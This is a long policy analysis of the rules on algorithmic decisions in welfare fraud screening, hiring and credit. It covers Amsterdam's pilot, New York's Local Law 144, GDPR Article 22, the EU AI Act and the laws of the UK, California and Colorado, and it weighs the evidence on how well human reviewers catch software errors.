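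Since 2020, staff had used the word "discrimination" in describing only four complaints. This could mean that discrimination is rare, or that applicants don't recognize it because, like refused borrowers, they see only their own case.

The draft also announces a pilot in which the city would keep checking people on the basis of suspicion and add checks on people chosen at random. The random checks would show how many problems caseworkers miss and, with enough cases, whether they miss more in one group than another. The draft gives no date for the pilot. In June 2025, Guo and colleagues reported that the city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

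The Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie, the Dutch labour inspectorate, has looked at caseworkers more closely, though it studied how they adapt benefits to personal circumstances rather than how they screen for fraud. Between March and June 2025 it interviewed 18 caseworkers in nine municipalities and discussed the same kinds of fictional case with them. Caseworkers differed even within one municipality, so two of them might judge the same application differently. Team leaders and quality staff told the inspectors that their routine checks gave little insight into these differences. Fictional cases could also be used to test fraud screening, in pairs that differ only in nationality, but caseworkers would know they were being tested.

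### Objections to scoring applicants at all

In late 2021, city staff presented the project to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates. In March 2022, long before the results came in, the council advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the model's use of age, which the city then dropped. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, later agreed that the caseworkers' process discriminated too, and said the council had always held that view.

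Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city, argued that the reweighting could not make the model fair. A model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes, and such biases would be hard to find. In November 2023 he advised the city to end the project because it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the project was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned whether a city should judge people by data on past behaviour at all. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and don't apply.

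His first argument also applies to caseworkers, whose treatment of migrant women in particular postal codes is even harder to check. The other objections don't depend on how the model compares with people. Someone who opposes the city searching applicants' data for fraud has no reason to change their mind because caseworkers are biased, though they might object to the caseworkers' investigations too. Giving applicants more rights might not persuade them either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

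These objections have gained ground since the pilot. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and asked agencies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Bodaar ruled out another attempt to assess welfare applicants with AI ("Niente, zero, nada"). Elsewhere in Dutch government, the rules for algorithms still in use have had limited effect. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (Gemeente.nu, 2026) reports that officials often don't know the national framework for algorithms or find it too complex, and that register entries are incomplete.

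### Whether stopping was accountability at work

On one view, Amsterdam did what a careful government should. It tested the model, disclosed the code, let journalists run their own tests, and stopped before a biased system could affect many more people. No law forced it to stop. Groot Wassink had required the city to be certain it could prevent unintended discrimination, and the pilot did not meet that condition.

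Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, calls the outcome "a bit like no decision", because it restored a process that had its own biases. The condition was also unrealistic. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on fairness in algorithms, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it is almost impossible to completely prevent an algorithm from discriminating, and that discrimination can only be established after it has happened. The city admits that caseworkers would not meet the condition either.

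Groot Wassink later told the council that critics would rightly have attacked a decision to continue with a model that showed enormous bias. Even so, the decision to stop does not seem defensive, because the published results suggest that continuing would not have been better for applicants. The model sent more people to investigation, but those investigations did not find problems at a higher rate, which was reason enough to stop whatever the bias test showed.

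The case against the city is stronger on what it did after the pilot. It had tested its caseworkers for bias only once, to provide a benchmark for the model. It could have kept scoring applications without acting on the scores, as it did before the pilot, and used disagreements between caseworkers and the model as an ongoing check on both. But that would have meant processing every applicant's data for no direct benefit to them, which the Participation Council had already called disproportionate. Repeating the bias test on the caseworkers' own choices would need no risk scores. The Participation Council can no longer press the city to do this, because it ceased to exist in 2024.

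## New York City's audit law for hiring tools

New York City, like Amsterdam, regulates software more strictly than the people who do the same work. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to publish figures on how their hiring software treats applicants of different sexes and races, but no law requires the same figures for their recruiters. Employers can also avoid this requirement if people have enough weight in their decisions, which is very close to the situation the critics describe.

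### What the law requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021. *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains the requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

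The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants and the impact ratios. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and what the tool assesses. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but need not cover age or disability.

Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to act on a bad audit result. A company whose tool passes half as many women as men may keep using it, unless another discrimination law forbids that. The first violation costs $500, and later ones cost up to $1,500 a day, so an employer fined the maximum every day for a year would pay about $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. Candidates can't sue under the law, but they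 can complain to the DCWP.

### Computing the ratios

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor compares pass rates. If it passes 100 of 200 men and 66 of 150 women, the rates are 50% and 44%, and the impact ratio for women is 44 / 50 = 0.88, above the usual warning line of 0.8.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The table uses invented figures for a company that received 1,000 applications and interviewed the 100 people with the highest scores.

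| Measure | 600 men | 400 women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 310 (51.7%) | 190 (47.5%) | 0.92 |
| Scored in the top 100 | 72 (12%) | 28 (7%) | 0.58 |

The company has to publish 0.92, although 0.58 describes who got an interview. *Auditing the Audits*, a study of 116 published audits by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, lists this kind of mismatch with actual practice among the audits' main weaknesses.

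Missing data also weakens the audits. In the first example, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such gaps could move a result by assuming that all *x* missing people belong to one group:

selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

The pass rate for women could then be anywhere from 66/200 to 116/200. If the rate for men stays at 50%, the true ratio could be as low as 0.66 or as high as 1.16, compared with the published 0.88. Some race or sex data was missing in 83% of the audits. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. That figure drops to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. The city does not let auditors infer missing race or sex data.

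Auditors may also pool data from different jobs and employers, which can hide bias. Suppose a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women for sales jobs. Women's pass rate for engineering jobs is 0.6 times men's, but the pooled rates are both 30%. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

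### Two employers, one tool

The law covers software only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. In April 2023 the DCWP issued a final rule that limited this to three situations:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer uses the output with other criteria and gives it more weight than any other one.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

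Wright and colleagues note that two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties. In a hypothetical example, both ask a recruiter to rate each applicant out of 100 and combine the rating with the tool's score. Employer A gives the tool 60% of the weight, and employer B gives it 40%.

| Applicant | Tool's score | Recruiter's rating | Employer A's total | Employer B's total |
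|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 70 | 82.0 | 78.0 |
| Second | 60 | 72 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| Third | 75 | 68 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Fourth | 40 | 71 | 52.4 | 58.6 |

Employer A needs an audit, while employer B can argue that its recruiter counts for more. Yet both rank the applicants in the tool's order, and if each interviews two people, both choose the two that the recruiter rated lowest. The recruiter's ratings differ by only four points, so they barely affect the totals at either weight. The city could try to bring B back within the law by arguing that the tool overruled the recruiter, but it would need B's individual scores, which B doesn't have to publish.

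Screening creates a similar problem. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, a September 2023 article by Fleischer-Black in the Cybersecurity Law Report, the lawyer K.C. Halm considers a tool that cuts a pile of résumés to 30 for people to read. People may choose carefully among the 30, but nobody has reviewed the applicants the tool excluded, and Halm thinks the employer has arguably relied on the tool alone to reject them. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, says that in many cases recruiters won't review all of the lowest-ranked applications.

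### What turned up on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired graduates of Cornell University, so it leans towards professional jobs.

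The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

1. The employer doesn't use such a tool.
2. It uses one and hasn't heard of the law.
3. It uses one and has decided that the law doesn't apply.
4. It accepts that the law applies and is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
5. It has an audit and keeps the results private to limit its risk.
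6. It has an audit and notifies candidates by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents where they are hard to find.

Only the first reason is consistent with employers returning to human decisions, but it also applies to employers that never used a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count compliant employers but not noncompliant ones.

They also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but did not say whether they had no tool or had one they considered exempt. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. This is the clearest example in the cases so far of a rule on algorithms making an organisation stop using one for some of its decisions. If recruiters took over, the company now decides who advances in New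 York without publishing any ratios. But this is only one reply, and the company did not say what replaced the tools.

From July 2023 to November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits. They found 116 in 44 reports, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new report in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use. Some audits used invented applicants, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function.

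More than half of these audits (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8, but Wright and colleagues found only nine among 386 ratios (2.3%). The two results are closer than they look. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If low ratios occur at random at that 2.3% rate, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. Some low ratios will also be chance results from small groups. Fleischer-Black describes an audit by the insurer The Hartford that covered two jobs with about 140 applications each and included a warning that its ratios "may be volatile or meaningless".

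### What auditors and lawyers heard in 2023

Fleischer-Black's interviews explain some of the missing audits. Paul White, who audits companies for bias, said several clients put their audits aside after the April 2023 rule changed the definition. They told him that people were involved enough in their decisions that the law did not apply. The lawyer James Sherer had heard the same from organisations that did not consider their tools "sufficiently determinative".

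These clients had been preparing for audits and dropped them when the definition changed. Nobody in the article describes a company that gave its recruiters more say that spring. The testimony therefore shows that companies described their existing process in a way that put it outside the law, but not that anyone new was making the decisions. Some of the descriptions may have been accurate, since the rule was written to exclude employers whose recruiters really decide. Wright and colleagues found no vendor whose tool removed people from hiring entirely, so almost every employer can truthfully point to a person somewhere in the process.

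A company could use its own records to check whether its recruiters' judgment affects who gets interviewed. It does if they interview many applicants with low scores and turn down many with high ones. If nearly everyone they interview comes from the top tenth of the ranking, their review probably has little effect, unless they would have chosen the same people without seeing the scores. The company could test that by hiding the scores from recruiters for a few hundred applications, but the law doesn't require it to.

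Kumarasamy also saw companies debate internally whether to stop using AI tools in New York City, but did not know whether any had done so. Other lawyers saw reasons to keep using them. One thought the city too important a labour market to treat separately, and Sherer warned that removing its unusually diverse applicants from a company's pool could make the tool's ratios worse everywhere else. Adjusting a tool's description also costs far less than hiring more recruiters for one city.

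### The risk of publishing a bad ratio

Employers have another reason to avoid or hide an audit, unrelated to who makes the decisions. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a ratio below 0.8 as evidence. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools the law clearly covered and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool.

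Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that the city will fine it the yearly maximum of $547,500, an expected cost of $5,475. Suppose also that posting a ratio of 0.7 raises the chance of a $5 million lawsuit by half a percentage point, an expected cost of $25,000. Not posting the ratio is cheaper unless the chance of the fine exceeds about 4.6%. This result depends heavily on the lawsuit's cost, which is invented. Wright and colleagues argue that a federal case could cost an employer much more than the city's fines, but the settlement they cite, over iTutorGroup's software that screened out older applicants, was for $365,000.

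This motive is hard to separate from the argument about human involvement. A company afraid to publish its ratios has reason to claim that its recruiters make the decisions, and a company whose recruiters do make them would say the same. White's clients might have feared publication all along and welcomed the new definition as a lawful way to avoid it. Good ratios would be evidence against that explanation, but an employer that shelves its audit doesn't publish them.

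The federal part of the risk has since shrunk. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who used to chair the federal agency that enforced the workplace version of the effects test, describes the Trump administration's attack on it. The CFPB has dropped the effects test from its lending rules. Private suits continue, and The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) covers one against a dominant supplier of recruitment software. If fear of federal regulators had been the main reason for silence, more audits should have appeared since 2025, but both searches of employers' websites ended before then.

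### When audits make algorithms more obscure

Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, use an economic model to ask when the threat of an audit leads a company to make its algorithm harder to understand. The company's algorithm may do something harmful. The company chooses *x*, how explainable the algorithm is, and *p*, the probability that it behaves properly, to minimise its expected cost:

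*C*(*x*) + *Ψ*(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*)*m* *η*(*x*)*F*

*C* is the cost of moving away from the algorithm's natural level of explainability, and *Ψ* is the cost of the company's own checks. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the probability of misconduct, the probability *m* of an audit, the probability *η* that the audit detects the misconduct, and the fine *F*.

Explainability makes the company's own checks cheaper, but it may also make the regulator's audit more likely to detect misconduct. Suppose a more explainable algorithm would save $20,000 in checks and raise the audit's chance of detecting misconduct from 40% to 60%. If the chance of misconduct is 10%, the chance of an audit is 50% and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million = $10,000, so the company still saves $10,000 overall. With a fine of $3 million, the expected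 fine rises by $30,000, and the company is better off with a less explainable algorithm. In the full model, a higher fine doesn't always have this effect, because the company also responds by complying more and the regulator adjusts how often it audits.

Lambin and Raizonville prove that audits always encourage companies to invest in explainability if it doesn't affect the regulator's chance of success. Local Law 144 seems to fit this case, because an auditor can calculate an impact ratio for a tool that nobody understands. The law therefore gives employers little reason to make their software harder to understand.

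An employer may still want to obscure how it uses the software. In the example of employers A and B, the written weights decide whether the law applies. If an employer never sets weights and just tells recruiters to "consider" the score, the city has much less evidence that the law applies. That employer may also struggle to explain its own decisions if it is sued. This goes beyond the model, which assumes the company has already committed to an algorithm and can't switch to people. A company that could switch would compare the obscure algorithm with recruiters, whom no audit covers.

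### Enforcement and the outlook in 2026

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP.

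Both reviews covered companies that researchers had listed as having published audits. The 17 potential problems concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and how companies posted results. Neither review checked the much larger number of employers that had published nothing, so the Comptroller's figures can't show how often claims of human involvement are false. In a press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller acknowledges that the DCWP had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

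The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It relies mainly on complaints, and in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its then commissioner told the City Council that it had received few. But applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Mayuga also said the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law.

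Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency promised to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools, which could reveal whether recruiters ever look beyond the top of the ranking. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, so it may never visit an employer that stays silent.

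The agency has since become more aggressive. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money, more staff and a new data division, and lawyers are telling companies to list the hiring tools they use. WilmerHale suggests commenting on proposed rules, but those rules cover fees and chatbots, not hiring. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still named the Comptroller's audit as the notable development under Local Law 144. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the DCWP.

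Wright and colleagues would change the definition so that the law covered any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers A and B would then both need an audit, and neither could avoid one by adjusting its weights. An employer that still wanted to avoid publishing its ratios would have to stop scoring applicants for New York jobs, as one company says it did. The change would produce more audits, but it would also give employers more reason to return decisions to recruiters. As a partial remedy, Wright and colleagues suggest making employers report on the alternative to the tool as well. If that included impact ratios for recruiters' decisions, an employer that dropped its software would still have to publish figures.

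## Laws that turn on human involvement: the EU, the UK, California and Colorado

New York City's hiring law applies only when software has enough influence on a decision. Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado have similar thresholds but cover a much wider range of decisions, including loans, housing and medical care.

Suppose hiring software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the employer has a clerk click "confirm" on each rejection. At five seconds a click, the work takes 75 minutes and costs about $56 at $45 an hour. If the law treats the clerk as the decision-maker, the employer no longer has to tell those 900 people about the software, explain the result or hear their objections, even though the clerk changed no one's result. The written rules in all four jurisdictions reject this kind of review, but it is harder to say how a regulator or an applicant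 would find out that it was happening.

### "Solely" in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If a human takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and only the GDPR's general rules on personal data remain.

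The EU regulators' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) warn companies not to fabricate human involvement. Under the guidelines, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Companies are also advised to record how far people are involved and at what stage. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app over alleged fraud. The court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions, so Article 22 applied.

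The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A lender had refused an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

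A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by putting an employee between the score and the refusal. But the court did not define how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. A regulator could check a lender's records for this pattern, though careful staff using an accurate score might produce the same pattern.

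In February 2025 the same court set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the system used and how it used them to reach the result. Sending a complex formula would not be enough, but describing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. This duty to explain is stronger than the US credit notice requirement, but it applies mainly to decisions that Article 22 covers.

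The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. The proposed text keeps the word "solely" but would let a company rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the decision. That would make full automation easier to justify, so companies would have less reason to pretend that a person decides.

### Oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Providers can exempt some systems by showing that the systems don't materially influence decisions, and the "human veneers" that Yew and colleagues expect might help them do so. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a tool that scores candidates remains high-risk even if a manager interviews them all.

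Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to interpret its output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The employer must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously harms them, even when a human helped make it.

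These duties were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

### The UK's "meaningful" involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new articles, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A company judging this must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

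The Act also loosened the restrictions, so companies may now make fully automated decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

A useful side effect of the looser rule is that companies have less reason to add a nominal human reviewer. Under the old rule, a company that couldn't rely on consent, a contract or a law could automate a decision only by putting a person in the process. Now it can admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards, so a nominal reviewer would save it only the cost of those safeguards.

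### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed regulating software that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a reviewer treats as a key factor. The final rules cover only technology that will "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. According to National Law Review, this still includes simple rule-based tools such as credit scoring when no one really reviews the result, and can even include a spreadsheet.

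Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, explains the test for human involvement. A reviewer must:

1. Know how to interpret and use the software's output.
2. Review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
3. Have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the software. If not, from 1 January 2027 a covered business must tell people about the software before using it and describe the human's role. Afterwards, people can ask how the software processed their data and what output it gave. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, except for some hiring tools that assess only a candidate's ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. The rules apply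 only to businesses above certain size thresholds, one of which is annual revenue of roughly $28 million.

The change from "facilitate" to "replace" matters most where people and software share a decision. Under the draft, a score that a manager relied on heavily would have triggered the duties even if the manager made the decision. Under the final rules, the same manager's involvement can take the tool outside the duties. The employer first decides for itself whether the duties apply, and if it gets this wrong, applicants won't know to complain, as in New York.

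California's legislature also passed Senate Bill 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a person to gather and review other evidence, which is harder to fake than a signature approving the system's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, and Senator Jerry McNerney returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 947.

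### Colorado puts the burden on the employer

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The 2026 replacement drops all three, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and focuses on what companies tell people after a bad outcome. It covers companies of any size, and its threshold is much lower than California's.

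The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes duties when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The trade group CCIA (2026) objected that this threshold is far lower than California's and asked for a stricter one.

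The state attorney general's office had to decide how to tell whether a score had influenced a manager. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the office's August draft presumed influence if the output was a score, rank or similar inference, the decision-maker saw it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that a decision matching the score doesn't prove that the score caused it, and asked for objective signs of real human involvement.

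The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. Influence is now presumed for a score or rank that the employer reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker:

- independently analysed substantial information besides the output
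- had enough time to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to reach their own view
- made a decision that was not consistent with the output

In the August version, agreement with the score was part of what triggered the rules. In the adopted rules, disagreement with the score is one kind of evidence in the employer's favor. A manager who rejects the top-scoring candidate therefore still has to account for the score, but can cite the rejection as evidence.

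If the presumption stands, the employer must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what role the software played. It has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm it within 10 days and finish within 45, without help from AI. The Act requires this second reviewer to be trained, to consider the available primary evidence and not to default to the software's output. The employer only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

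The law firm Proskauer advises employers to consider changing their processes so that tools don't materially influence decisions and the law doesn't apply. An employer could make a real change, by giving its managers more say or hiding scores from them, or it could do little more than describe its process differently, as Paul White's clients did in New York. The advice shows that some lawyers see the threshold as something to manage, but it doesn't show what any employer has done.

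The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state can't yet enforce it. In April the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the U.S. Justice Department joined the case. In its *Minute Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado barred the attorney general from starting investigations or enforcement until it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The bar also applies to any replacement law passed in the same session. The state can't later penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling.

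xAI has 28 days from final adoption of the rules to file its request. That would be 17 December if the November adoption counts as final, but Staney describes the rules as adopted and not yet final. Even after the pause, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general's office has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

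### One hiring manager under four sets of rules

Suppose an employer has offices in Berlin, Leeds, Los Angeles and Denver and is large enough for California's rules to apply. Each office advertises one job and gets 200 applications. Software scores each office's applications and passes the top five to the hiring manager, who reads the candidates' work samples, interviews them, looks at their scores and hires one. A rejected interviewee then asks what part the software played.

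| Office | Do the interviews end the special duties? | What the employer would need to show | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, GDPR | Probably | The manager had authority and competence and considered other data | In force |
| Berlin, AI Act | No | Trained, competent oversight, and logs | Due December 2027 |
| Leeds | Probably | The manager's involvement was meaningful | In force |
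| Los Angeles | Yes, if all three conditions hold | The manager understood the score, analysed it with other information and could decide | Starts January 2027 |
| Denver | Only if the employer rebuts the presumption | Records of the manager's own review | Starts January 2027, enforcement paused |

In Berlin and Leeds, the interviewee can still use the general right of access to get a copy of their personal data, which should include the score. Neither employer has to explain how the software produced the score unless the score effectively decided the outcome. After 2027, the Berlin interviewee may also be able to ask what role the software played.

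In Los Angeles, the result depends partly on whether the manager was taught to interpret the score. Without that training, the first condition fails and the candidate gains a right to information and perhaps an appeal. Losing those rights in exchange for a trained manager may be a good trade, because the manager should make better decisions, but the candidate can't check whether the training made any difference.

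Denver's case is almost identical to an example in Colorado's rules. Because the manager saw the scores, the rules presume that they mattered. Staney reports that the manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the work samples and interviews. A manager who took the top name from a ranked list without looking at anything else could not rebut it. If the rebuttal succeeds, the candidate gets no disclosure, and the evidence stays in the employer's files unless the attorney general asks for it.

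As with the résumé-screening tools in New York, the interviews do not help the applicants the software has already excluded. The software made 195 of the 199 rejections in each office, and these would probably count as automated in all four places. Nominal review would be most tempting here, since an employer could have someone skim the 195 files so that the rejections no longer counted as automated.

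### How well reviewers catch errors

All these tests assume that a qualified person with time and authority will notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 policies. He argues that people are poor at overseeing algorithms, and that the policies do harm because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool and lets officials blame the front-line worker when it fails. Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it, with both open to public review before the tool goes into use.

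Later experiments mostly support the first part of the argument. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45%. All of them could see the image and had the authority to disagree, so they would have met several of the legal conditions for a real review.

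In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones, but they followed severely biased recommendations up to about 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers with no job to fill and no interviews to draw on, so a real manager might resist biased recommendations more.

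People do sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions by staff who screen reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff, who had other information about each case, were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

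Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. But where people were better than the AI on their own, the combination tended to beat both. The case for a human reviewer is therefore strongest when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, as an interviewer may, and weakest when the reviewer is a clerk who sees only what the software has already processed.

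Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine roles that a person in an automated process might play, including correcting errors, giving reasons, treating the applicant with dignity and taking responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should specify the role and give the person what it requires. On this view, a human step can be justified even if the person is poor at catching errors, but lawmakers who rely on a reviewer to prevent biased decisions still need the evidence Green demands.

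### Making the review checkable

An employer that wants proof that its managers really review candidates can borrow double reading from radiology. Managers would rate candidates before seeing any score, and the employer would store a record of each step. An auditor could then compare the changes managers made after seeing the score with the job performance of the people hired.

Auditors could also test reviewers by adding invented applications with wrong scores. If they added ten, a reviewer who normally catches half of all errors would miss all ten about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 60% for a reviewer who catches only 5%. Such a test would reveal much more than a statement that the reviewer had authority and training, but Colorado's list of evidence doesn't include it.

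Colorado's presumption still makes decisions easier to audit than the other human-involvement thresholds do. It gives an employer that claims its managers decide a reason to record what they looked at and how long they had. Some of this evidence is easy to fake, since software can log 15 minutes on an open file and a manager can reject a high scorer now and then. But a regulator who gets the records can compare a manager's decisions with the scores across hundreds of candidates, which is impossible if nobody kept either.

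Complying may cost employers less than showing that a human decided. Suppose a company rejects 200 interviewed candidates a year. If a manager takes ten minutes to document each independent review, at $45 an hour, the documentation costs $1,500. Sending 200 disclosures at $2 each and giving an hour-long human review to the six people who ask for one costs $670. These figures are invented and leave out lawyers' fees, but they suggest that a cheap enough notice duty gives employers little reason to claim that a human decided.

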